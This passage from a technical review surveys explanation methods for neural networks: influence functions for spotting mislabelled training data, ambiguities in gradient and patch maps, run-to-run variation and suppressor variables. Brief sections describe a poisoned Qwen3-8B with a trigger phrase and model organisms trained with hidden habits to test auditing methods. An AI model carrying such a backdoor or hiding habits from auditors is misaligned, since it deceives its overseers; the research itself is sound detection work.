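TracIn probably has trouble because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the network becomes confident. A trusted image that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.99 has an error of only 0.01, so it contributes almost nothing, and the ranking depends mainly on the minority of trusted images that the network finds hard. The derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1 however confident the network is, so confidence doesn't shrink a trusted image's contribution in this way. This should matter most for a method that adds up results from copies of the network saved late in training,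 when mislabelled examples have a much larger effect on the weights than correct ones. The argument follows from the way Li and colleagues factor the formula, but they didn't test it directly, and it doesn't explain why the logit did worst with the other two methods. The logit does have a weakness, which is that it can rise without changing the prediction if all ten logits rise equally.

The best choice also depends on how many labels someone has time to check. In the top 1% of the ranking, about 450 images, GradSim and LiSSA were right 99.5% of the time when they used the logit, and less often when they used either alternative.

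Methods that only looked for training images resembling the trusted ones performed at or barely above chance because they ignored the training labels.

Removing the top 10% of images in TracIn's logit ranking and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for its loss ranking. Removing a random 1% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, but removing a random 10% lowered it by only 1.7. The lost images are unlikely to explain why the smaller removal lowered accuracy more, so retraining itself probably shifts accuracy by a point or two, which makes the gains from both rankings less certain.

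The same choice matters for language models that learn from written explanations. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had wrong answers and another 500 had correct answers but rationales copied from other questions. Scores based on the answer's logit or margin detected the wrong answers well, with areas of 0.64 to 0.94, while scores based on the rationale loss barely beat chance, at 0.11 to 0.13. The order reversed for the mismatched rationales, where GradSim reached 0.60 with the rationale loss and 0.24 with the answer margin. An investigator who scores examples only by their answers could therefore miss most of the training examples behind the model's bad explanations.

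### Human mistakes and rare examples

People don't mislabel examples at random. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) tested a method on CIFAR-10N, which has human annotators' labels for the CIFAR-10 images.

The method starts from each example's gradient in the final layer and measures how many directions the gradients spread over. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation along direction $k$, the effective rank is

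$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Four equally important directions give a rank of 4. If one has 97% of the variation and the others have 1% each, the rank is about 1.2. Bathula and Joshi found that the rank rises while a network memorises wrong labels and falls afterwards, presumably because mislabelled examples pull the weights in directions that correct examples seldom use. They score each example by how much the rank drops when they leave it out, measured at the point in training where the rank peaks.

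Bathula and Joshi scored 2,048 images from CIFAR-10N, of which annotators had mislabelled 39.7%, or roughly 810. Among the 100 images with the highest scores, 94.4% were mislabelled. The ranking was much weaker further down, and a randomly chosen mislabelled image outscored a randomly chosen correctly labelled one only 61% of the time. Bathula and Joshi say that the score isn't meant as a general detector, and that ranking by loss or confidence can separate mislabelled from correctly labelled images better overall.

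Bathula and Joshi also checked whether the score merely picks out difficult images. In an experiment with half the labels flipped, correct images with a high loss had scores near zero on average, while wrong labels that the network had already memorised scored far higher. This is good evidence that the score doesn't just measure difficulty in general, but the evidence is weaker for the penguin. A rare image that the network has memorised has a low loss, so they would have counted it among the ordinary correct images, where a few unusual scores might barely change the average. They concede that some truly difficult examples may already have low loss.

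A person should review the highest-ranked training examples before deleting any. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* that data cleaning can remove valuable edge cases and examples from minority classes.

### Which part of the training image mattered

Even when the right training image is at the top of the list, it may not be obvious what the network learned from it. Bacha and George combine influence scores with heat maps. They compute the cosine similarity between the gradients of a training image and a test image, then differentiate that similarity with respect to the training image's pixels. This produces a heat map of the training image that depends on the test image. If a training photograph shows a dog and a person, the map highlights the dog when the test image shows a dog, and the person when it shows a person.

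In one test, researchers trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of every training image of a sheep. The network then misclassified many sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, applied to one of these sheep, highlighted the animal. It could not highlight the square, which wasn't in the image. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the new maps highlighted the square.

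Bacha and George also ran a numerical check on 1,000 pairs of training and test images. They kept only the top-scoring tenth of the pixels in a training image, trained for one more step on those pixels, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random tenth. When they kept 70% of the pixels, the advantage over random selection was too small to distinguish from zero.

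A harmful training image can have a correct label. When the network misclassified one sheep as a dog, the most harmful training images were one of a dalmatian, which looks somewhat like the sheep and was presumably labelled correctly, and one showing both a dog and a sheep. The maps are also computed from gradients, so they have the same weaknesses as gradient maps of test images.

### Do mislabelled examples have unusual attributions?

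Jin and colleagues claim that noisy examples have unusual attribution patterns because the network has to rely on irrelevant features to fit them. This appears to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who found in 2020 that heat maps for mislabelled photographs look much like normal ones.

Both findings could be true, because the two groups measured different things. Adebayo and colleagues compared two networks' pixel maps of the same photograph. Jin and colleagues multiplied the activation of each neuron in a hidden layer by its gradient, then sorted the training examples into two clusters by these scores. A hidden layer could respond unusually to an image whose pixel map looks ordinary.

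But the experiments by Jin and colleagues provide little evidence about wrong labels. Their abstract mentions label noise, but according to the experimental section, they tested only noise in the features. They corrupted half of the training images, and corrupted images are very likely to produce unusual activations. Their score also doesn't use the label, so changing a label affects the score only if the network has learned from that label.

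The sorting had mixed results even for corrupted images. At two of the four noise levels tested, retraining on only the examples the method judged clean made almost no difference to accuracy. It lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 68.6% at another level and raised it from 68.2% to 70.7% at the highest. The 2020 result therefore still stands for mislabelled photographs. A fairer test of the claim would run the hidden-layer score on flipped labels before and after the network memorises them.

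### How fragile the estimates are

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the Hessian is invertible, and that the change in an example's weight is tiny. Deep networks often violate the first two assumptions, and removing an example is not a tiny change. Basu and colleagues (2021), cited by Li and colleagues, found that the accuracy of influence functions in deep networks depends on depth, regularisation and the training data.

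Their own experiments show how quickly the estimates can diverge. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For a logistic regression, where the assumptions hold, tau between the rankings from removing an example and from giving it extra weight was 0.98 when the extra weight was very small and 0.77 when it was large. For a small convolutional network, tau was close to zero.

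Li and colleagues argue that much of this isn't error, because the methods estimate different quantities. One is the effect of taking one more training step on an example, and another is the effect of reweighting the example and training to a new minimum. In the logistic regression, the rankings by these two effects had a tau of only 0.04, so two methods may produce almost unrelated rankings even when each estimates its own quantity roughly correctly. That seems fair, but it does little to help someone decide which labels to check. Performance also varied between networks. LiSSA did well on ResNet-18, but on MobileNetV2, a network for mobile devices, it was at best slightly better than chance, and with the logit it was no better than chance.

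The most direct check is to retrain without the suspect examples. Li and colleagues did this with a version of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 examples, 500 of which were poisoned to make it answer wrongly when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. In that context, the phrase produced a wrong answer 81% of the time. After they removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest by the answer's logit and retrained the model, the rate fell to 5%, the same as after removing all the poisoned examples. Removing 500 random examples left it at 81%.

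## Why the training loss does not fix the explanation

A network's explanations can mislead even when every training label is correct and the network predicts all of them, because the loss depends only on the labels and the predicted probabilities. One can easily construct two networks that give the same probabilities for every input but whose explanations differ in accuracy. Both have the same loss, so training cannot favour the one with the more accurate explanations.

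### Adding the same amount to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take a network with logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ for its $C$ classes and add the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to each of them before the softmax step:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

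Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit $f_i(x)$ does not change the softmax probabilities or the loss for any input, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any smooth function, the gradient map of a single logit can show almost any pattern.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and logits of $2x_1$ for "bird" and 0 for "dog". The gradient of the bird logit is (2, 0), which correctly shows that only $x_1$ matters. Adding $g = 5x_2$ to both logits changes the bird logit to $2x_1 + 5x_2$ and its gradient to (2, 5), so a saliency map would rank $x_2$ as the more important input. Yet the probability of "bird" is $1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$ in both networks, which does not depend on $x_2$.

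Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did the same thing to the image network VGG19. They summed the activations at the top left of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the picture, whether they were meant to locate a soccer ball or a dog. The network's probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added term, because the loss has no gradient with respect to it.

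Lerma and Lucas distinguish this from a network that has learned a shortcut. If a network relies on a watermark, a map that highlights the watermark reveals a real problem with the network. Here the highlighted corner has no special effect on the prediction, so the map is wrong.

They also suggest that something similar could happen by accident. Let $a$ be the input to the last layer, let $p_c$ be the predicted probability of class $c$, and let $t_c$ be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class $c$ is $(p_c - t_c)\,a$. The $p_c$ and the $t_c$ each sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the class weights, which stays at its random initial value. The accidental effect is probably much milder than the deliberate one, because the average of many random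 weight vectors is usually small, but the loss does not correct it.

### Why gradient maps still look sensible

If the loss leaves logit gradients so free, it is puzzling that the maps of ordinary networks often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an answer based on a second way to interpret a logit. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and rearranging gives

$$f_i(x) = \log p_i(x) + \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

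The first term is the prediction. The second is the same for every class, and we can interpret it, up to a constant, as the logarithm of how common the picture $x$ is in the data. Under this interpretation, the logit for a class measures how typical the picture is of that class. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits makes pictures with a high $x_2$ more typical of both birds and dogs, without changing the prediction.

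Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that gradient maps look sensible when this implied model of the pictures is close to the real distribution. They tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version of the network with an extra penalty that brought the implied distribution closer to the real one, and another with a penalty that pushed it away. They then replaced the pixels that each network's map ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy fell. The first version's maps identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's maps, and the second version's maps were the worst. However, the first version classified only 72.2% of pictures correctly, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network.

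A network whose maps seem better might just tolerate missing pixels better. A test of this used each network's maps to choose which pixels to remove from the inputs to the same ordinary network. The maps from the first version still did better than the ordinary network's own maps. This is odd if a gradient map is supposed to describe the particular network it came from. The two networks had the same training data and may use similar features, but a clear gradient map probably also shows, in part, what the objects look like, whichever network produced it.

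The paper leaves open why ordinary training should produce a good implied model of the pictures. It advises against using logit gradients for interpretation unless the network was trained with one of the helpful penalties.

### Explaining a difference between logits

A simpler remedy is to explain the difference between two logits. The added function cancels in $f_{\text{bird}} - f_{\text{dog}}$, which in the example is $2x_1$ for both networks, with a gradient of (2, 0). In general, $f_i - f_j = \log(p_i/p_j)$, so the probabilities determine the difference. With more than two classes, someone has to choose which class to compare against, or subtract the average of all the logits. The choice of class matters because the features that distinguish a bird from a dog may differ from those that distinguish it from an airplane.

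Explaining the probability itself also removes the ambiguity, and the Grad-CAM maps that Lerma and Lucas computed from probabilities were the same before and after their change. But *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) shows that the gradient of a probability vanishes as the probability approaches 0 or 1. In the example, when $x_1$ is 3, the probability of "bird" is 0.998 and its gradient with respect to $x_1$ is only 0.005, while the gradient of the logit difference is still 2.

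The guarantee holds only if the two networks agree exactly on every possible input. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a small, rapid ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by as much as $m\epsilon$ for each input. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 while the slope changes by up to 10. Real networks may not be this jagged, but two networks whose predictions appear identical in every test can still have different gradients.

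### Retraining only the last layer

Developers often build an image classifier in two stages. A large network, called the backbone, first learns general visual features. A small last layer then learns to turn those features into classes. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) kept several backbones frozen and changed only the last layer, which has less than a tenth of the weights.

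They first built two versions of a network's last layer, which differed only in that one had the same vector added to every class's weights. For any input, this changes every logit by the same amount, so both versions make identical predictions. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. To test the explanations, they arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and measured the share of a class's positive attribution that fell on its own photograph. The share was 65.7% with one version and 11.9% with the other.

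Gairola and colleagues then trained the last layer with either the usual softmax cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Adding a constant to every logit changes binary cross-entropy but not softmax cross-entropy. With a backbone from DINO, which learns from unlabelled images, the grid score rose from 52% under cross-entropy to 92% under binary cross-entropy. With one from CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, it rose from 19% to 51%. They conclude that how the last layer is trained affects attributions more than how the backbone is trained.

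Some of that gain may come from how the maps are scored. The grid score counts only positive attributions, and a shared shift can move many attributions across zero. However, binary cross-entropy also did better in most of the pixel-removal tests. Grad-CAM and a method that multiplies gradients by inputs showed no consistent improvement on ordinary backbones, though. For vision transformers, the improvement ranged from 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the method and the backbone.

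The two trained layers aren't strictly equivalent, because changing the loss also changes the probabilities. The first pair of layers is therefore clearer proof that the loss does not determine the map. The second comparison shows how much an ordinary training choice can change the map.

### Different computations with the same output

Some explanation methods, such as integrated gradients, depend only on how the output responds to the input. If integrated gradients are used to explain the difference between two logits, with the same baseline, two networks that give identical probabilities for every input will get identical scores. Sundararajan and colleagues made this property one of their axioms and called it implementation invariance.

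Methods that use activations inside the network lack this protection, because different internal computations can produce the same output. The clearest example comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and the last layer, or classification head, usually takes only this token as input.

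Researchers often also apply the head to the patch tokens, although it was trained only on the class token. This gives each patch its own logit for a class such as "elephant", and the logits form a map of where the network supposedly detects the elephant. The idea comes from the logit lens, a similar technique for language models.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested whether these maps mark the object. For each image, they compared the average score of the patches on the object, $S_{\text{obj}}$, with the average score of the background patches, $S_{\text{bg}}$. Their measure $\mathcal{A}$ is the share of images with $S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}$. They call a network aligned if $\mathcal{A}$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. These are some of the results on PartImageNet++, a set of photographs in which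 the objects are outlined:

| Network | $\mathcal{A}$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | not given |

The first two networks have the same architecture and similar accuracy, but their maps are nearly opposite. (Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.) Of the 25 classifiers in the study, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. Every network that had learned to match images with captions, like CLIP, was inverted. Someone who trusted DeiT-S/16's map would usually conclude that the evidence for the elephant was in the grass around it.

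When Schaffer and colleagues compared only the directions of the tokens, DeiT-S/16 scored 1.3%, so differences in token magnitude don't explain the inversion.

$\mathcal{A}$ is fairly crude because it ignores the size of the difference between object and background. A middling value can also hide two opposite patterns. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L/14, for example, the maps were inverted for animals and unexplainable for everything else. A high value doesn't prove faithfulness either, since a map can mark the right object without showing what the network used to recognise it.

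Schaffer and colleagues trained hundreds of small vision transformers to find out what determines which pattern a network shows. They used artificial images, each with a small patterned square somewhere in random noise. Noise strength had the greatest effect. The classifiers tended to produce aligned maps when the noise was strong and inverted maps when it was weak. But the outcome also depended on chance. For some settings of the image-and-caption networks, only one of three random seeds gave an inverted network, and in one setting the three seeds produced an aligned, an inverted and an unexplainable network. Networks trained on the same task performed about equally well.

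### One optimal classifier with three kinds of map

These experiments compare networks with similar accuracy, not identical outputs. Schaffer and colleagues close that gap with a theorem about a toy transformer.

The toy image is a row of numbers, one of which is the object. For a given class, the patch at position $n$ provides a positive amount of evidence $e_n$, and the best possible classifier uses the logit $\log v + \beta$, where $v$ is the sum of all the $e_n$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The transformer's attention step adds $\alpha v$ to every token, where $\alpha$ is one of the network's weights. The class token started with no evidence, so it now contains $\alpha v$. The head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta$, which gives $\log v + \beta$ whatever the value of $\alpha$.

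A patch token already contained its own evidence, so after the attention step it contains $e_n + \alpha v$. Applying the head to it gives

$$\log\!\left(v + \frac{e_n}{\alpha}\right) + \beta$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, patches with more evidence score higher. If $\alpha$ is negative, they score lower. If $\alpha$ is very large in either direction, all patches score almost the same. Suppose the object provides evidence of 6, two background patches provide 1 each, and $\beta$ is zero:

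| $\alpha$ | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.64 | 2.20 |
| −1 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 2.09 | 2.08 |

The theorem covers $\alpha > 0$ and $\alpha \le -1$. On average over images, the maps are aligned for positive $\alpha$ and inverted for $\alpha \le -1$, and they become uninformative as $|\alpha|$ grows. All these networks compute the same optimal classifier with the same logits, so we cannot distinguish them even by comparing logits.

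Schaffer and colleagues list several limits. The toy model has one-dimensional images, a single object and one attention step. It also needs more numbers per token than there are classes, and real vision transformers often have fewer. The patch tokens it decodes do not affect the loss, whereas those in most of the experiments do, although a separate check on real networks found the same pattern for both kinds. The theorem shows that all three kinds of map are possible but does not predict which one a real network will have. The study does not cover gradient-based methods.

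It does show that a low loss is not evidence for the usual interpretation of a patch map. The choice among the three must depend on something else, such as the data, the optimiser, the random seed or an extra training term that rewards interpretability.

### Variation between training runs

Chance also affects more common explanation methods. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 from different random starting weights on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. All reached between 87.4% and 89.1% accuracy. For each photograph, the researchers averaged the 30 explanation maps and divided the overall size of the average by that of the standard deviation. A ratio below 1 means that the differences between the maps are larger than what they have in common.

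| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 |
| LIME | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 |

Grad-CAM's advantage may be partly due to its coarse maps, which have less detail to vary. Even so, some of its maps differed enough between networks to suggest different interpretations. For one photograph of a golf ball, the gradients of different networks highlighted areas that barely overlapped, though the researchers had picked that example for its variability.

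The starting weights were only part of the cause. When every network started with the same weights and only later random choices differed, such as the order of the training images, the average ratio for gradients rose from 0.69 to 0.83. In further experiments on pictures of clothes, simple linear networks varied least. Their loss has a single lowest value that every run approaches, whereas deeper, nonlinear networks can settle at many different points.

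The gradients came from single logits, so some of the variation may come from a term shared by all the logits, which softmax cancels. Repeating the measurement with differences between logits would show how much of the variation that term explains.

Woerl and colleagues propose training many networks and averaging their maps. The noise falls with the square root of the number of networks, so averaging over 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5. For SHAP, the ratio would rise from 0.39 to roughly 2.1. This requires 30 training runs, and the average still depends on the architecture and the training settings.

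The average is also useful only to readers who want to learn about the world. A pathologist studying which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's growth can use it. But a patient who asks why the hospital's network rated their sample as high-risk needs an explanation of that network, and an average over 29 others may include features it never uses. Averaging would not help with the patch maps either, because if half the networks are aligned and half are inverted, their average mostly reflects how many networks are in each group.

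### Language models with the same habit

The same problem affects tests of explanation methods for language models. Researchers often try these methods on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a hidden habit, because they then know what a correct explanation should include. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way the habit was trained affects how easy it is to find.

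The researchers chose three harmless habits: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained each habit into small language models in seven ways. Some models learned from example conversations, some from invented documents, and some from pairs of better and worse answers. In one version, the researchers mixed the habit into data that the model's original developers had used late in training. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often on test prompts. Most rates were within 6 percentage points of the rate for the version that used the original developers' data.

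One of the explanation methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. Another language model, which had no information about the habit, tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. Its success varied widely between models with the same habit, as did the results of three other explanation methods. The ranking of the training methods mostly changed from habit to habit. Habits mixed into the original training data were usually among the hardest to find, which was one of the few consistent patterns.

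The largest drop came from distillation, in which a new model learns from text written by a model that already has the habit. The oracle led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the distilled ones. The rate was 5.6% for distilled models when the first model had learned from pairs of answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that unnatural training text may leave traces that make a habit easy to find, and that distilled models don't inherit those traces.

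Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which seems to conflict with the results for image networks. One likely reason is that these models all started from the same trained network instead of from random weights. The researchers also ran this check only on the cake facts, which the methods rarely found, so the results had little room to vary.

Both base models had only about a billion parameters, and the habits were much simpler than the deception researchers ultimately hope to detect. Two models that show a habit equally often on test prompts may also behave differently elsewhere. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt any explanation method that has succeeded only on models trained in one way.

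### Should different networks have different explanations?

One could reply that none of this is an error. The networks differ internally, so a faithful explanation of each should differ as well.

This reply is a good answer to much of the variation between training runs, since conflicting maps may each be faithful to their own network. Woerl and colleagues agree that the variation doesn't make the methods bad, because a method that describes the model precisely should pick up such differences. But the reply helps the patient more than the pathologist, who wants to learn about tumours rather than about one network.

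A single-logit map can describe the logit correctly without explaining the prediction. In the example with $g = 5x_2$, the bird logit of the second network does depend on $x_2$, and the gradient shows this correctly. But the reader wanted to know why the network predicted "bird", and $x_2$ has no effect on that prediction in either network. The same applies to the two last layers with grid scores of 65.7% and 11.9%.

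The toy transformers really do differ in $\alpha$, and the patch maps reflect that difference, so someone could learn something from them about how a network stores its evidence. But most readers want to know which part of the image led to the answer. Replacing the object patch with background, which has evidence of 1, would lower the class logit from 2.08 to 1.10 in all three networks. The object is therefore equally important in each, but only one of the maps shows it clearly.

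The real vision transformers fall in between. Their outputs differ, so some differences between their maps may be genuine. But the usual interpretation assumes that a patch token represents "elephant" the same way the class token does, and an inverted map suggests that this assumption may be false for that network.

For the language models, how well the reply holds depends on what the investigator wants to know. A distilled model may well store a preference for Italian food differently, so a method that describes activations can reasonably be expected to describe it differently. But an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has a hidden preference should get the same answer for both models, and the methods often failed to provide it.

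## Why an accurate network can use features that readers misunderstand

The networks in the previous section could have different explanations because the loss did not fully determine their computation. But readers can also misunderstand a network even when there is only one optimal solution and the explanation describes it correctly. This can happen when the network relies on a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the label but improves predictions by helping to cancel noise in another feature.

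*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case, which has two features. One is a signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$, and the other is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = d$. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ recovers the signal exactly, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who interpreted the size of the weights as importance would conclude that both features contribute equally, although $x_2$ contains none of the signal.

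### A worked example

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a noisier version, which builds on an example that Haufe and other researchers published in 2014. The label $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

Here $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed noise terms with a mean of zero. In one setting, their variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and their correlation is 0.8.

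Because of that correlation, $x_2$ helps to estimate the noise in $x_1$. The best estimate of $\eta_1$ is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, times $x_2$:

$$0.8 \times \frac{0.894}{0.707} \times x_2 \approx 1.012\,x_2$$

The optimal classifier subtracts a multiple of $x_2$ from $x_1$ and uses the sign of the result to predict the label. It is linear, so it is equivalent to a single-layer neural network. Wilming and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1, which gives 0.70 for $x_1$ and −0.71 for $x_2$. The weight on $x_2$ is larger in absolute value, even though $x_2$ contains no information about the label.

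It earns that weight by making the classifier more accurate. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ makes a mistake when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. Subtracting the estimated noise reduces the remaining variance from 0.8 to $0.8 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 0.288$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracies are

$$x_1 \text{ alone: } \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{0.8}}\right) = \Phi(1.12) \approx 87\%, \qquad \text{both: } \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{0.288}}\right) = \Phi(1.86) \approx 97\%$$

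A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

The weights depend on the features' units. If both features had a standard deviation of 1, the weight on $x_2$ would be about half the weight on $x_1$, and no choice of noise in this two-feature example could make it larger. But the weight on $x_2$ would not be zero, so a reader would still see $x_2$ listed as a feature that matters.

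*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical case similar to the earlier example of age and blood pressure. A model uses sex to adjust a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, and a clinician may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

### What the explanation methods report

Most of the methods that Wilming and colleagues analysed give $x_2$ a score other than zero. For the example above, some of the scores are:

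| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Covariance pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

The gradient of a linear model is just its weights, for every input. LIME's linear surrogate has weights in roughly the same proportions.

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the squared error rises. Shuffling $x_2$ lowers accuracy from 97% to 81%. A network that never used $x_2$ would do better than this, because the shuffled values add noise instead of cancelling it.

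Shapley values vary from case to case. In one case, the label is +1 and the noise is −0.9 in both features, so $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = -0.9$. This value of $x_1$ alone is almost uninformative, but the negative $x_2$ suggests that noise has pushed $x_1$ down. The classifier gives a score of 0.71 and correctly predicts +1.

Calculating Shapley values requires the model's expected score when only some of the features are known. The interventional version, also called marginal, fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones. For a linear model whose features average zero, each feature's Shapley value is then its weight times its value, which gives 0.07 for $x_1$ and 0.64 for $x_2$. About 90% of the credit for a correct prediction therefore goes to $x_2$, which is unrelated to the label. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same values.

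The conditional version, also called observational, fills in missing features with values that are typical given the known ones. Knowing only $x_2$ leaves the expected score at zero, knowing only $x_1$ raises it to 0.08, and knowing both raises it to 0.71. So $x_2$ adds nothing if it comes first and 0.63 if it comes after $x_1$, for an average of 0.31. The remaining 0.40 goes to $x_1$.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. Here, that change is to lower $x_1$ by 0.50 and raise $x_2$ by 0.51, so a reader might conclude that $x_2$ influences the outcome.

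One might hope that a test of faithfulness would catch the problem. Pixel flipping, a standard one, removes a feature and checks whether performance falls. For a linear model, that means setting the feature's weight to zero. The squared error then rises by

$$w_1^2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.8 = 0.494 \times 0.64 \times 0.8 \approx 0.25$$

where $w_1$ is the weight on $x_1$, the 0.8 in the square is the correlation and the last 0.8 is the variance of $\eta_1$. Accuracy falls from 97% to 87%. The test therefore confirms that $x_2$ is important, and an explanation that highlights $x_2$ passes. That result is correct as a statement about the classifier. But the test has no way to warn a reader who takes the highlight to mean that $x_2$ is related to the label.

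### Scores based on covariance

The pattern method, from the 2014 work, calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output. For $x_2$, the contribution through $x_1$ and the direct contribution cancel:

$$0.703 \times 0.506 - 0.711 \times 0.5 = 0$$

The 0.506 is the covariance between the two features. (The published formulas for the pattern score of $x_1$ and for integrated gradients contain slips, so the figures here come from the definitions.)

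The cancellation reflects the fact that this classifier's output is statistically independent of $x_2$. A graph of the average output at each value of $x_2$, with $x_1$ varying as it does in the data, would be flat. A partial dependence plot, which changes $x_2$ while ignoring its relationship with $x_1$, would instead slope downwards.

Wilming and colleagues also compared methods on artificial 64-pixel images. Each image had a class signal in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class in the upper left and upper right. A method that highlighted the upper right was therefore highlighting a suppressor. For each of several signal strengths, the researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on them.

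The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest. Methods based on covariance or a similar idea separated the class pixels from the rest almost perfectly. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Some methods gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

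For the one image the paper shows, the maps from the two best methods for single images looked much like their average maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image. Such a map may be good evidence about which pixels differ between the classes, but it explains little about why the classifier made this particular prediction.

### Requiring an association with the label

Haufe and colleagues turn this into a criterion, the statistical association property. An attribution method has the property if it gives a feature importance only when the feature and the target are statistically associated:

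$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

The pattern method satisfies this in the worked example, while gradients, LIME, permutation importance and both versions of Shapley values violate it.

The criterion considers each feature on its own, but a feature can also matter in combination with others. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes between how much a feature improves predictions by itself and how much it adds once all the other features are known. Here, $x_2$ does not improve accuracy by itself, but it adds 10 percentage points once $x_1$ is known.

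Suppressors aren't the only features that help predict a label while being independent of it. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin, and the label is 1 if the results differ. Each result is independent of the label, but the two together determine it. A method with the statistical association property would have to assign both coins zero importance, which seems plainly wrong.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. (Their own example, the product of two coin flips, doesn't quite show this, because each coin is associated with the product.) They argue that only causal knowledge can distinguish useful combinations from suppressors, and illustrate this with a patient who ignores the instruction to skip breakfast before a blood test:

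$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise}$$

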